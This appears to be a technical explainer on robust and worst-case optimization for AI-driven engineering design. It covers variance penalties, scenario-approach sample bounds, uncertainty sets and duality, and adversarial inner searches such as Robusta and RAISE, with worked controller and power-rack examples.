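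The members were scored by their weight of steel, and the load cases set limits instead of being averaged into the score. In operation, the platform could tilt by no more than 5° on average and 10° at most. Stresses had to stay within the allowed values, the structure's natural frequency had to avoid those of the turning rotor, and fatigue damage over 25 years had to stay below a third of the amount counted as failure. These limits reject a design that fails in a storm no matter how much steel it saves, whereas an average could let the savings make up for the failure.

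The resulting foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than the 278 tonnes that TuQiang needs, a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower.

Yu and colleagues then submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which checks marine structures against its rules. Its reviewers sent three rounds of questions, first on stability, then on strength and fatigue, and finally on the moorings and extreme conditions. After the team answered them and refined the design, the society granted approval in principle, which confirms that the concept meets the rules. The detailed design and construction still need separate checks.

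The approval is good evidence that an AI optimizer can meet a professional list of load cases, but weaker evidence that its designs aren't brittle, because the search limits came from the same kind of rules as the review. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator cannot fully model breaking waves, or wind and waves from different directions. They say these conditions require wave-tank tests or simulations too demanding to be practical, and that any claim about surviving a typhoon requires a full-scale prototype.

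They also treat the approval as proof that their automatic scoring of finished designs predicts what a regulator will accept. One submission is not enough to show this, especially since they submitted only their highest-scoring design and changed it during the review.

### Penalizing spread as well as the average

Two designs can have the same average cost even if one is steady and the other swings widely. Engineers who prefer the steady one can add a penalty for the spread:

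score = mean cost + k · standard deviation of the cost.

The standard deviations are 8.9 for controller A, 3.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 34.5 | 21.4 | 18.7 |

Controller B has the best score when k is below about 1.07, and controller C does above that. Someone has to choose k, and here choosing 1.1 instead of 1.0 changes which controller gets built.

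The standard deviation also penalizes results that are better than average. Suppose an engineer improves B so that its cost on ordinary days falls from 13 to 8, and nothing else changes. The new controller is never worse than B, and its average falls from 15.0 to 13.0. But its standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 4.9, so at k = 2 its score worsens from 21.4 to 22.8, and an optimizer using this score would reject the improvement.

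The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi made low variability a central aim of industrial design. His method separates control factors, which the designer sets, from noise factors such as temperature or wear, which vary in use. The designer tests each combination of control settings under the same range of noise conditions and chooses the one whose performance varies least. The designer then adjusts another setting, one that barely affects the variation, to bring average performance to its target.

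Li, Huyse and Padula point out that minimizing variation is most practical when adjusting the average costs almost nothing. If a machine cuts every rod 2 mm too long, someone can correct the length by moving the stop. A cooling controller has no such adjustment for its energy use. Minimizing variation alone would select C, although B is cheaper in 90% of the weather.

When lower values are better, Taguchi's usual measure is the average squared cost, which equals the squared mean plus the variance. This is 356 for A, 235 for B and 328 for C, so B is again the best. Squaring gives extra weight to high costs and never penalizes a reduction, so the improved version of B would score better on this measure.

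### How many scenarios a guarantee requires

For one class of problems, engineers can calculate in advance how many scenarios make a design reliable, without a separate held-out test. Calafiore and Campi introduced this method, the scenario approach, in the mid-2000s, and Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give an introduction to it. The method does not use an average. It requires the design to stay within a limit in every sampled scenario, and the limit can itself be a cost h that the optimizer pushes down as far as possible:

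minimize h, subject to f(x, sᵢ) ≤ h for i = 1, …, N.

The cost must be convex in the design variables, which means that a design halfway between two others never costs more than the average of the two. If the scenarios are independent random draws and

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d),

then with confidence 1 − β the best design exceeds its limit in at most a fraction ε of all conditions. Here d is the number of variables, including h.

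With ε = 0.05 and β = one in a million, a controller with three settings (d = 4) needs 713 scenarios, while a finely described shape with 1,650 variables needs about 66,600. Increasing confidence by lowering β to one in ten billion adds only about 370 scenarios in either case, because β appears inside a logarithm.

The theorem works because only a few scenarios determine the result. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled scenarios hold the best design in place, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Those others therefore act much like a held-out test. The exact condition behind the formula is

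Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, for i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With d = 1 this becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the same rule that gave 59 fresh scenarios for a finished design. The exact condition also asks for fewer scenarios than the simple formula: 418 for 4 variables and about 37,000 for 1,650.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini illustrate the method with a controller that cancels noise in a system whose properties are uncertain. The controller has two settings, so d = 3, and they chose ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, which requires 5,206 scenarios. The resulting controller keeps the output variance below 1.16 for all but 1% of possible systems. On the system with nominal properties, their equations give it a variance of about 0.12. A controller designed for that system alone achieves zero there, but its variance exceeds 1.16 on some of the other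 systems.

Control engineers still use the formula, for example in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026). The software toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) computes related risk bounds for convex problems.

### Why the formula does not cover agentic search

These numbers only illustrate the scale for a loop in which an LLM writes programs or proposes shapes. A program has no fixed number of variables to use as d. The objective is also rarely convex, so the number of scenarios that determine the design can exceed d. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) gives an example in which removing any one of six constraints changes the best design. Finally, the theorem describes the true optimum, whereas an AI optimizer returns the best design it found before its budget ran out.

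Campi, Garatti and Ramponi replace d with k, the size of a subset of the scenarios from which the same procedure would have produced the same design. The engineer measures k after the search. With N = 1,000 scenarios and β = one in a million, the design fails in at most 5.4% of conditions if k = 6, and in at most 7.7% if k = 11. These are cautious upper limits. Garatti and Campi (2021), in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, show that intervals for the risk centre on k/N, which is 0.6% for k = 6.

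The result covers procedures that do not find the true optimum, but it is hard to apply to an AI optimizer. The basic way to find k is to remove one scenario at a time and repeat the whole search, up to 1,000 times here. An LLM may also write a different program in each repeat even if the removed scenario was irrelevant, so the engineer would have to keep every random choice the same across repeats. If no smaller subset reproduces the design, k equals N and the theorem gives no guarantee. Under the rule for finished designs, any design that passed 249 fresh scenarios would support the same 5.4% claim. Testing is therefore usually the better choice if new scenarios are available, and the theory is more useful when field data are too scarce to set any aside.

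*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends the theory to requirements that the search did not use. For example, an engineer could design a controller to be stable, then use the same data to bound how often it lacks a chosen safety margin. The method still assumes that adding scenarios the design already handles would not change the design, which an LLM-driven loop does not ensure.

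One special case does suit AI optimizers. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) considers requirements of the form g(x) ≤ b(s), where the scenario s sets the limit but does not affect how the design x performs. Its example is deciding which power stations to run so that supply meets an uncertain demand. Only the highest sampled demand matters for each requirement, however complicated the plan is. The number of requirements therefore takes the place of d, and the guarantee holds for any design that meets them all in every sampled scenario, including one proposed by an LLM. With 24 hourly requirements and the same ε and β as before, 1,513 scenarios would be enough. Most software falls outside this case, because the input size changes how the program performs.

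### Where averaging fails

A sample can miss rare and severe scenarios. Heatwaves make up 10% of days in the example, so a sample of ten random days has a 35% chance of including none. Controllers A and B have the same average cost, 14.0, over all other weather, so B's advantage comes entirely from heatwaves. If the sample has none, the choice between A and B depends on chance. Even a sample of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of missing an event that happens one day in a thousand.

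Including the event in the sample may not help either. If a shutdown costs 1,000 units and happens one day in a thousand, it adds only 1 unit to the average daily cost. A design that allows the shutdown but saves 2 units on each of the other 999 days would still score better than one that prevents it. That is a bad choice if the shutdown destroys equipment or endangers people.

The sample may also come from the wrong distribution. Suppose the engineer draws scenarios from a mild year in which the four kinds of weather had probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A then averages 12.4 and B 13.7, so the loop picks A, even though A's average is 1.6 higher than B's in the climate where the design will run. The guarantees of the scenario approach also hold only for conditions drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

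Finally, a sample covers only the kinds of conditions that someone chose to include. Lyu and colleagues averaged over five flight conditions, all close to cruise. This made the wing's front edge less sharp, but they write that improving it further would require additional conditions, such as low-speed flight. Likewise, a weather generator for the cooling controllers could produce a million days of weather without ever simulating a pump failure during a heatwave.

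## Optimizing for the worst case in a defined set

Unlike an average, worst-case optimization needs no probabilities. The engineer defines an uncertainty set U, which contains every scenario the design has to withstand, and looks for the design x whose highest cost over that set is lowest:

minimize over x: max f(x, s), for s in U.

Engineers call this a min-max problem. With all four kinds of weather in the set, the highest costs of the cooling controllers are 40 for A, 24 for B and 19 for C, so C has the lowest worst-case cost. Choosing C instead of B raises the average cost by 3.1 and lowers the cost during a heatwave by 5.

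The choice would be the same even if heatwaves came on one day in ten thousand. An operator with good weather statistics would find that wasteful, but it also keeps data from a mild year from tipping the choice towards A, as they did with the average. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski add in *Robust Optimization* (2009) that a probability means less to someone who takes a risk only once. A person who plays the lottery every week for decades can expect the results to reflect the odds, but a person saving for retirement gets only one result from one pension fund.

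### Highest cost and highest regret

"Worst case" can also refer to regret, which is how much worse a design does in a scenario than the best available design for that scenario. Minimizing the highest regret gives a different winner:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Highest regret | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 21 | 40 |
| Design B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
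| Design C | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 19 |

Every controller has a high cost in a heatwave, so B's cost of 24 is only 5 more than the lowest of the three. C avoids those 5 units but costs 8 more on every ordinary day.

Regret is often the better criterion for software. Sorting a million records takes longer than sorting a thousand, so an optimizer that minimizes the highest run time responds only to the largest input. A program could become ten times slower on small inputs without changing its score. Relative regret, which divides each run time by the best known time for that input size, puts all sizes on the same scale.

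However, a design's regret depends on which other designs exist. Suppose someone adds a controller D that costs 5 in heatwaves and 60 in all other weather. Nobody would build D, but it raises B's regret in a heatwave to 19 and C's to 14, so C now has the lowest maximum regret. An AI optimizer keeps producing new designs, so it has to recompute old regrets or measure every design against a fixed reference, such as the original program.

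A, B and C all have their highest costs in heatwaves. An engineer who therefore misread "worst case" as "optimize for heatwaves" would pick D, whose own highest cost is 60. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, call the usual statement that robust optimization "optimizes for the worst case" too vague for a related reason. Choosing a design before learning the conditions can give a different answer from choosing it afterwards.

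Even the plain min-max criterion can fail to decide between designs. A controller that costs 12 on ordinary days and otherwise matches C has the same highest cost, 19, so the two tie. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis, which first solves the min-max problem and then optimizes for ordinary conditions without raising the highest cost.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

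Four kinds of weather make a short list, but many problems have dozens of uncertain numbers that can each take any value in a range. Robust optimization handles them best when they appear in a linear constraint,

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, with aⱼ = āⱼ + âⱼζⱼ.

Here xⱼ is a design variable, āⱼ the nominal value of its coefficient, âⱼ the largest deviation and ζⱼ an unknown number between −1 and 1. For a given design, uncertainty in coefficient j can add at most dⱼ = âⱼ|xⱼ| to the left side. The design is safe if the nominal total plus a safety margin stays within b, and the margin depends on the shape of the uncertainty set:

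| Set | Deviations it contains | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Every ζⱼ between −1 and 1 | d₁ + … + dₙ |
| Ellipsoid | ζ₁² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω² | Ω · √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) |
| Budget | \|ζ₁\| + … + \|ζₙ\| ≤ Γ, with every ζⱼ between −1 and 1 | The sum of the Γ largest dⱼ |

The box, which Soyster studied in 1973, includes the case in which every coefficient takes its worst value at once. This is very unlikely when there are many coefficients and they vary independently. The ellipsoid excludes such combinations. The budgeted set, which Bertsimas and Sim proposed in 2004, also excludes them and is easier to explain, because it allows at most Γ coefficients to reach their worst values together, where Γ is a whole number.

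For example, a power feed might supply four racks of servers that normally draw 80 kW in total, but individual racks can exceed their normal draw by up to 8, 6, 4 and 2 kW. The box requires a feed of 80 + 20 = 100 kW. With a budget of Γ = 2, only the two largest deviations count, so 80 + 8 + 6 = 94 kW is enough. An ellipsoid with Ω = 1 requires 91 kW.

### How duality makes the constraint solvable

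A robust constraint stands for infinitely many ordinary ones, one for each point in the set. Gorissen and colleagues describe three steps that replace them with a short list. For the four racks and Γ = 2, the first step writes the safety margin as a small optimization problem of its own:

maximize 8ζ₁ + 6ζ₂ + 4ζ₃ + 2ζ₄, with each ζⱼ between 0 and 1 and a total of at most 2.

The second step uses a theorem of linear programming called duality. Every linear maximization problem with an optimal solution has a partner, its dual, which is a minimization problem with the same optimal value. In this case the dual is

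minimize 2z + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄, with z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ for each rack and no negative values.

Setting z = 5 makes the smallest allowed p values 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the total is 10 + 4 = 14, the same margin as before. Setting z = 0 gives 20, and no choice gives less than 14.

The third step drops the minimization. If the nominal total plus 2z + p₁ + … + p₄ fits within the limit for at least one allowed choice of z and p, then the nominal total plus the true margin also fits, because the true margin cannot be larger than 2z + p₁ + … + p₄. The solver can therefore choose z and the p values as extra variables along with the design. When the design variables also set the size of the deviations, dⱼ becomes âⱼ|xⱼ|, and the constraints are still linear after a standard substitution for the absolute value.

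With 100 uncertain coefficients and Γ = 31, listing every set of 31 coefficients that could deviate together would take more than 10²⁵ constraints, while the dual form needs 101 extra variables and about as many extra constraints. An ellipsoidal uncertainty set turns a linear program into a conic quadratic program, which is slightly harder to solve, but standard solvers also handle it efficiently.

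The method is much less powerful outside linear problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, note that a robust quadratic problem can be NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is a box, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. For convex quadratic constraints, they offer a solvable approximation that protects against the whole box and is never stricter than exact protection against a box π/2 (about 1.57) times as large.

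### What a smaller budget buys

Bertsimas and Sim called the performance that a design gives up for protection the price of robustness, and their budget lets an engineer choose how much to pay. If the deviations are independent, average zero and stay within their ranges, the chance of breaking a constraint with L uncertain coefficients is at most

exp(−Γ² / (2L)).

This limit covers cases in which more than Γ coefficients deviate. When all the dⱼ are equal to d, it follows directly from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that the sum of the independent deviations exceeds the margin Γd. Some racks draw more than usual while others draw less, so the total varies far less than the box allows.

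Suppose a server hall has a 1,200 kW supply and each rack draws 10 kW, give or take 2 kW. The number of racks that fit depends on the budget:

| Γ | Racks | Loss | Chance of exceeding the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | None | About 50%, if high and low draws are equally likely |
| 33 | 113 | 6% | Below 1% |
| 55 | 109 | 9% | Below one in a million |
| 100 (the full box) | 100 | 17% | Zero |

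Going from a 1% risk to one in a million means giving up four racks, and removing that remaining risk means giving up nine more. The limits in the last column are also cautious, and Bertsimas and Sim derived a tighter one. The column's formula is of little use when there are only a few coefficients. For the four racks in the earlier example, with Γ = 2, it guarantees only that the chance of an overload is below 61%.

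This calculation depends most on the assumption that the racks' power draws vary independently. If hot weather speeds up every fan in the hall, or one large computing job starts on all racks at once, 113 racks could draw 1,356 kW. An engineer who expects such shared causes should model each one as a separate uncertain quantity that affects every rack.

### Small errors in 90 linear programs

Optimizing for the worst case matters mainly because ordinary optimal solutions can fail when their data contain small errors. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. They assumed that coefficients such as −8.598819 came from measurements or forecasts and were therefore uncertain, but treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints as exact.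 They solved each problem as given, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still met the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution now violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those problems and reached 210,000% in one, PILOT4.

One PILOT4 constraint, printed in full in Ben-Tal and colleagues' book, shows the cause. The constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, the sum is one exact term of about 104,958 minus uncertain terms totaling about 104,935, so it only just meets the requirement. If the uncertain coefficients are off by 0.1%, the sum can fall short by 105, or 450% of the required minimum. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violates the constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases the shortfall exceeds 150%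 of the minimum.

The percentages may somewhat overstate the damage, because the right-hand side is tiny compared with the terms. A shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of the quantities involved, and whether that matters depends on what the constraint represents. Still, the objective didn't account for errors, so nothing in it penalized a solution that depended on large terms nearly canceling.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski re-solved the problems whose solutions had been fragile, using box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, which gave similar results. At an uncertainty of 0.1%, ten times the level at which 13 of the original solutions had failed, the robust solutions lost less than 1% of the objective in every problem. These problems probably have many nearly optimal solutions, some of which don't rely on large numbers cancelling.

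A robust design can also cost much more than that. In their 2002 paper, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna made of 40 rings, each with an adjustable signal strength. The goal was a nearly uniform beam with a strength close to 1 and as little stray signal as possible in other directions. The sets covered errors of up to 0.1% in the ring settings. The table gives the strongest stray signal, with the range over 100 random trials where there were errors:

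| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

If built exactly as designed, the robust antennas would have about four and six times as much stray signal as the ordinary optimum, but nobody could build the ordinary optimum accurately enough to get that advantage. An error of 0.1% can give it a stray signal of 97, so its rings' contributions must add up to at least 97,000 before they cancel. The shape of the set also matters, since the ellipsoid gave about 40% less stray signal than the box and withstood random errors almost as well.

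In a third example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a framework of thin bars to carry one given load as stiffly as possible. The optimal design was so specialized that another load, with only 1% of the force, could make it yield 17 times as much as the main load did. They then designed a framework for the main load together with any small load of up to 10% of its force. This framework was only 0.2% less stiff under the main load, and its worst result over the set was almost as good as its result under the main load. A mechanical part that an AI optimizer has scored under a single load could have the same weakness as the first framework, and scoring it under a few more loads might remove that weakness with very little loss of stiffness.

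### Objections to worst-case design

The best-known complaint about worst-case designs is that they are too cautious. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that a very large set can make decisions too conservative to be useful in practice. Ellipsoids and budgets partly address this, as the server hall shows. Ben-Tal and colleagues also defend some caution as ordinary engineering practice. Bridge designers, they say, routinely make bars 30 to 50% thicker than calculated to allow for model errors and rare conditions, and enlarging the set does the same systematically.

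Some of the caution comes from fixing every decision in advance. Gorissen and colleagues describe adjustable robust optimization, in which some decisions are made only after part of the uncertain data is known. For example, switching between the three cooling controllers according to the weather would keep the highest cost at 19, the same as using C alone, but lower the average from 18.1 to 13.3.

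A harder objection is that the result depends largely on which scenarios someone chooses to include in the set. If the set contains only ordinary days, the method selects controller A. If it contains everything except heatwaves, the highest costs for A, B and C are 22, 16 and 18, so the method selects B. With heatwaves added, it selects C. Worst-case optimization therefore still requires some judgment about probability, because leaving a scenario out treats it as impossible.

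Engineers can make the set less arbitrary by deriving it from data or from a tolerable failure rate, but Gorissen and colleagues warn of a common mistake. It seems natural to choose a set that contains the true values 99% of the time if the constraint should hold 99% of the time. Such a set is usually much too large, because the constraint also holds for many values outside it. With ten independent, normally distributed coefficients, an ellipsoid that contains the true values only half the time already keeps a linear constraint satisfied about 99.9% of the time. (Gorissen and colleagues give a far smaller failure rate because they use 9.3, the square of the ellipsoid's radius, in place of the radius.)

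Finally, the basic method promises nothing outside the set. Ben-Tal and colleagues state this openly as an assumption: the decision-maker answers for the consequences only when the data lie within the set. A robust design may happen to do well beyond it, as the antennas did with errors twenty times larger than planned, but the theory does not ensure this. Their extension, the globalized robust counterpart, replaces the sudden end of protection with a gradual one. It requires

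violation of the constraint ≤ α · distance of the data from U,

where α is a number that the engineer chooses. Inside the set the distance is zero, so the constraint must hold exactly. Outside it, the violation can grow only in proportion to how far the data have strayed. The extension still needs someone to think of the uncertain quantity. If the model of the cooling system has no variable for a broken pump, a broken pump has no distance from the set.

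### What carries over to a black-box score

Most AI optimizers evaluate designs with a black box, a simulator or test program that returns a score but no formula for it. The min-max objective is easy to use with a black box if the uncertainty set is a finite list of scenarios, one of the standard types in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015). The score function runs each design in every scenario and returns the worst score instead of the average, which takes the same number of simulations as averaging. Thompson and Layzell scored each circuit this way, using its worst result on four chips.

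Scoring a design by its highest cost gives the loop less guidance than scoring it by the average. If an LLM finds an edit that cuts C's cost on ordinary days from 18 to 12, the score stays at 19, C's highest cost, and a loop that keeps only improvements discards the edit. Adding a small fraction of the average to the score solves this. Showing the LLM the cost in every scenario also helps it choose which one to work on.

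Continuous sets are much harder, because duality requires a formula. *A trust-region method for derivative-free nonlinear constrained stochastic optimization* (2017) explains that engineers can compute the worst case analytically only for simple functions, and that a black box requires a global search over the whole set. Each design then needs its own search. *Particle Swarm Metaheuristics for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (2020) formulates the problem this way for designs that come out slightly different from the plan. An inner search looks for the worst nearby version of each design, and an outer search looks for the design whose worst version is best. This would suit the magnesium stent, because a factory might not reproduce its tiny corrections. *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (2018) notes that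 researchers have studied such methods far less than those for problems with explicit formulas.

The two approaches also err in opposite directions. In the example of the four racks, every allowed choice of z and p gave a margin of at least 14 kW, so a careless choice leads to a larger feed than necessary. An engineer who tried pairs of racks might test only the last two, find a margin of 6 kW and install too small a feed. A search through simulations has the same weakness because, apart from noise, the worst cost it finds can be lower than the true worst cost but never higher. An AI optimizer that compares hundreds of designs will tend to favour those whose worst scenario the search happened to miss.

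Testing only the extremes of each range is not enough. The worst point of a box is always a corner when the constraint is linear, but a program can fail anywhere, as Opus's sampling program did between two scored values.

The probability guarantee for budgets does not apply here either, because it depends on a linear constraint. Testing the finished design on fresh scenarios can still give an upper bound on how often it fails, but an estimate of its worst-case performance is only as reliable as the search for bad scenarios that produced it.

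## Searching for scenarios that break the current design

An optimizer can search for conditions that ruin a design while it is still improving that design, by running two searches together. The outer search proposes and improves designs, while the inner search looks for valid scenarios in which the current best design does badly. The optimizer adds those scenarios to the score, the outer search continues with the harder score, and the inner search then repeats on whichever design scores best.

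Suppose a loop chooses among the three cooling controllers by their highest cost, and starts with only the ordinary day in its score. It picks A, which costs 10. The inner search finds that A costs 40 in a heatwave and adds the heatwave to the score. The loop then switches to C, whose highest cost is 19. C costs no more than that in the other two scenarios, so the process stops. The loop has found the controller with the lowest worst-case cost with only two of the four scenarios in its score.

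The stopping rule has a short justification. Let S be the scored scenarios, U the full uncertainty set and x* the design with the lowest highest cost over S. For every other design x,

max f(x*, s) over S ≤ max f(x, s) over S ≤ max f(x, s) over U.

If the highest cost of x* over U is no greater than its highest cost over S, then no design has a lower worst-case cost. This holds only if the search for the best design and the search for the worst scenario are both exact. An LLM may never propose the best design, and a search through simulations may miss the worst scenario, so an AI optimizer that stops when this condition appears to be met isn't guaranteed to have found the design with the lowest worst-case cost.

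### Invalid scenarios, forgotten weaknesses and weak searches

An inner search that looks only for damage will often find it in conditions that cannot occur. In the task of placing LLMs on GPUs, for example, a model too large for any GPU makes every placement program fail. To exclude such cases, AIChilles, the tool that found the 49 weaknesses described earlier, uses a parser to extract the workload settings from the score function and an agent to infer their valid ranges and how they constrain one another. It then runs sample workloads on the original human-written program and revises the rules if that program fails. Zhou and colleagues never needed more than one revision. When they left the whole job to an agent, the number of settings it found varied widely between attempts.

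A workload can pass these checks and still be irrelevant. AIChilles prompts its agent to vary settings such as the number of GPUs even if the original program holds them constant, so the agent could find a weakness at 64 GPUs that doesn't matter to an operator who will always have eight.

The loop can also alternate between the same designs if each new scenario replaces the last. As noted earlier, controller D costs 5 in a heatwave and 60 in all other weather. A loop that scores designs only on the latest breaking scenario would switch from A to D after finding the heatwave, return to A after finding the ordinary day, and repeat this forever. Keeping every scenario prevents the cycle, though each one makes later evaluations slower.

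*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) keeps the old designs as well. Its system evolves heuristics, quick rules that find good but not always optimal solutions, for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It sorts the problems into a grid by features such as the spacing of the cities. Each cell stores up to three problems and the heuristic that solves them best, and a new heuristic replaces the old one only in cells where it does better. Finally, the system selects a small set of heuristics and uses the best answer any of them gives.

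On the round-trip problem, these answers were on average 9.57% longer than the optimum. Freezing the stored problems at the initial set raised this to 10.24%. Replacing the grid with a single ranked population raised it to 13.12%, because heuristics that excelled in one region but did worse on average dropped out. This change also removed other parts of the system, so losing those heuristics may not explain the whole increase.

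A weak inner search is the hardest of these faults to notice, because a design that has survived a poor search looks the same as a robust one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, random sampling and three other simple methods missed all six losses of solution quality that AIChilles found. Such losses often required a particular combination of settings, so changing one setting at a time did not reveal them. A single LLM agent told to look for every kind of weakness tended to find one crash and then propose variations of it. AIChilles instead gives each kind of weakness its own agent. It also counts how often each line of the program runs and steers the search towards workloads that produce new patterns in these counts.

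LLMs can strengthen the inner search, but asking one directly for hard problems may not be enough. Gungordu and colleagues tested three versions of their problem generator, each with the same budget of 5,000 evaluations, and measured how far five standard heuristics fell short on the resulting problems. The average gap was 141% when an LLM wrote the problems in one attempt, 150% with a conventional evolutionary search, and 182% when the LLM wrote a program for modifying problems and an evolutionary search applied it repeatedly. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) similarly uses LLMs to write programs that generate problems with a high ratio of the heuristic's cost to the optimal cost.

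### Robusta: breaking inputs from a formal analyzer

For some heuristics, a solver can calculate the breaking scenarios instead of searching for them by trial and error. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Robusta that does this, and tests it on traffic routing. A network operator wants to carry as much of the demand between nodes as the links' limited capacity allows. Microsoft has used a fast heuristic that sends each small demand along its shortest path and then computes optimal routes for the large demands.

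Karimi and colleagues illustrate how the heuristic fails with a network of five nodes. The links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 100 units, and a detour from 1 to 3 through nodes 4 and 5 can carry 50. The demands are 50 units from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2 and 100 from 2 to 3. The heuristic sends the small demand through node 2, which leaves room for only 50 units of each of the larger demands, so the network carries 150 units in total. Sending the small demand along the detour would let the network carry all 250.

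A tool called MetaOpt finds such cases from mathematical models of the heuristic and of the optimal solution. Its extension, XPlain, finds whole regions of similar inputs and lists the decisions on which the heuristic and the optimum differ. Robusta builds on these results:

1. For each region, one LLM call describes what the failing inputs have in common, and another turns this description and XPlain's list into suggestions for improvement.
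2. A loop similar to FunSearch writes new heuristics for that region, using the suggestions and some of the worst inputs. It keeps a heuristic that narrows the largest gap on the training inputs, or one that ties and differs from the others.
3. In use, the system runs the heuristic that belongs to the region of the current input.

In one region, a few large demands compete with many small ones for the same links. The specialized heuristic for this region routes the large demands first, the reverse of Microsoft's order. Such traffic is uncommon, but it can reduce performance by 30%.

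The main test used a network of 20 nodes and 30 links, five regions and OpenAI's o4-mini. Karimi and colleagues ran each method 20 times for 50 steps and compared the results on 1,500 held-out inputs. The gaps in the table are shortfalls from the optimum, as percentages of the original heuristic's shortfall:

| Measure | Robusta | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.5% | 14% |
| Average gap | 0.01% | 2.07% |
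| Run time (original heuristic = 1) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Robusta's largest gap was 28 times smaller than FunSearch's, but searching with inputs that break a heuristic does not alone explain the difference. In a separate comparison, evolving one heuristic per region instead of one for all regions reduced the largest gap by a factor of 13.3. The suggestions also helped. When Karimi and colleagues tested a single step of the search, short suggestions worked better than the raw inputs and explanations, which made the prompt much longer.

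The result comes from one small network, and Robusta computed breaking inputs only for the original heuristic. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each heuristic it analyzes, and LLMs could not write usable models of their own programs. A new heuristic could therefore have a weakness that none of the 1,500 inputs reveals. As the heuristics improved, the old inputs also stopped exposing failures, so Robusta had no more failures on which to base new suggestions.

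On a larger network of 196 nodes, the analyzer found a case in which the original heuristic fell 46% short of the optimum. A heuristic that Robusta had developed on the small network, and that nobody had adapted to the larger one, reduced the worst shortfall to 27%. This is a useful gain, but far from the near-perfect result on the small network.

### RAISE: attacks within a limited distance

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, avoid the need for a mathematical model by running each heuristic on candidate problems and observing how badly it does. Their inner search can therefore attack new heuristics as they appear. To exclude far-fetched problems, it stays within a distance ε (epsilon) of the training problems:

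maximize over h: min eval(h, s′), for every s′ within ε of some training problem.

Here eval is a score where higher is better, and the distance between two problems is the average absolute difference between their n features:

d(a, b) = (1/n) · Σ |aⱼ − bⱼ|.

The objective includes only the training problems when ε is zero and every feasible problem when ε is very large, so a very large ε means protecting against conditions that may never occur.

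In practice, RAISE scores each heuristic by its average over the collected problems instead of its minimum. Liu and colleagues found that using the minimum can make selection unstable, because a single outlier determines which heuristics survive. But averaging weakens the protection. A run that began with five training problems has six after the first attack, so the new problem counts for only a sixth of the score.

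The attacks happen every five generations of the outer search. In online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time, the inner search looks for a difficult distribution of item sizes. It describes each candidate distribution with 18 numbers, which control a mixture of nine basic shapes and the number of items. It starts with eight random candidates and, over four rounds, combines and alters those on which the current best heuristic performs worst. If a candidate lies too far from the nearest training problem, the search pulls it back to distance ε. With ε = 0.002, a candidate at distance 0.010 keeps a fifth of its difference from that problem. RAISE then adds the worst problem found to those used for scoring and rescores every surviving heuristic.

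Liu and colleagues trained their bin-packing heuristics on five problems drawn from one family of item sizes and tested them on five other families. The waste in this table is the number of bins used above a theoretical minimum, averaged over the five families, with 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200:

| Method | Waste |
|---|---|
| Best fit, the standard human rule | 1.95% |
| EoH, an LLM-driven search scored on the five training problems | 4.78% |
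| EoH-S, a similar search scored on 128 varied problems | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.93% |

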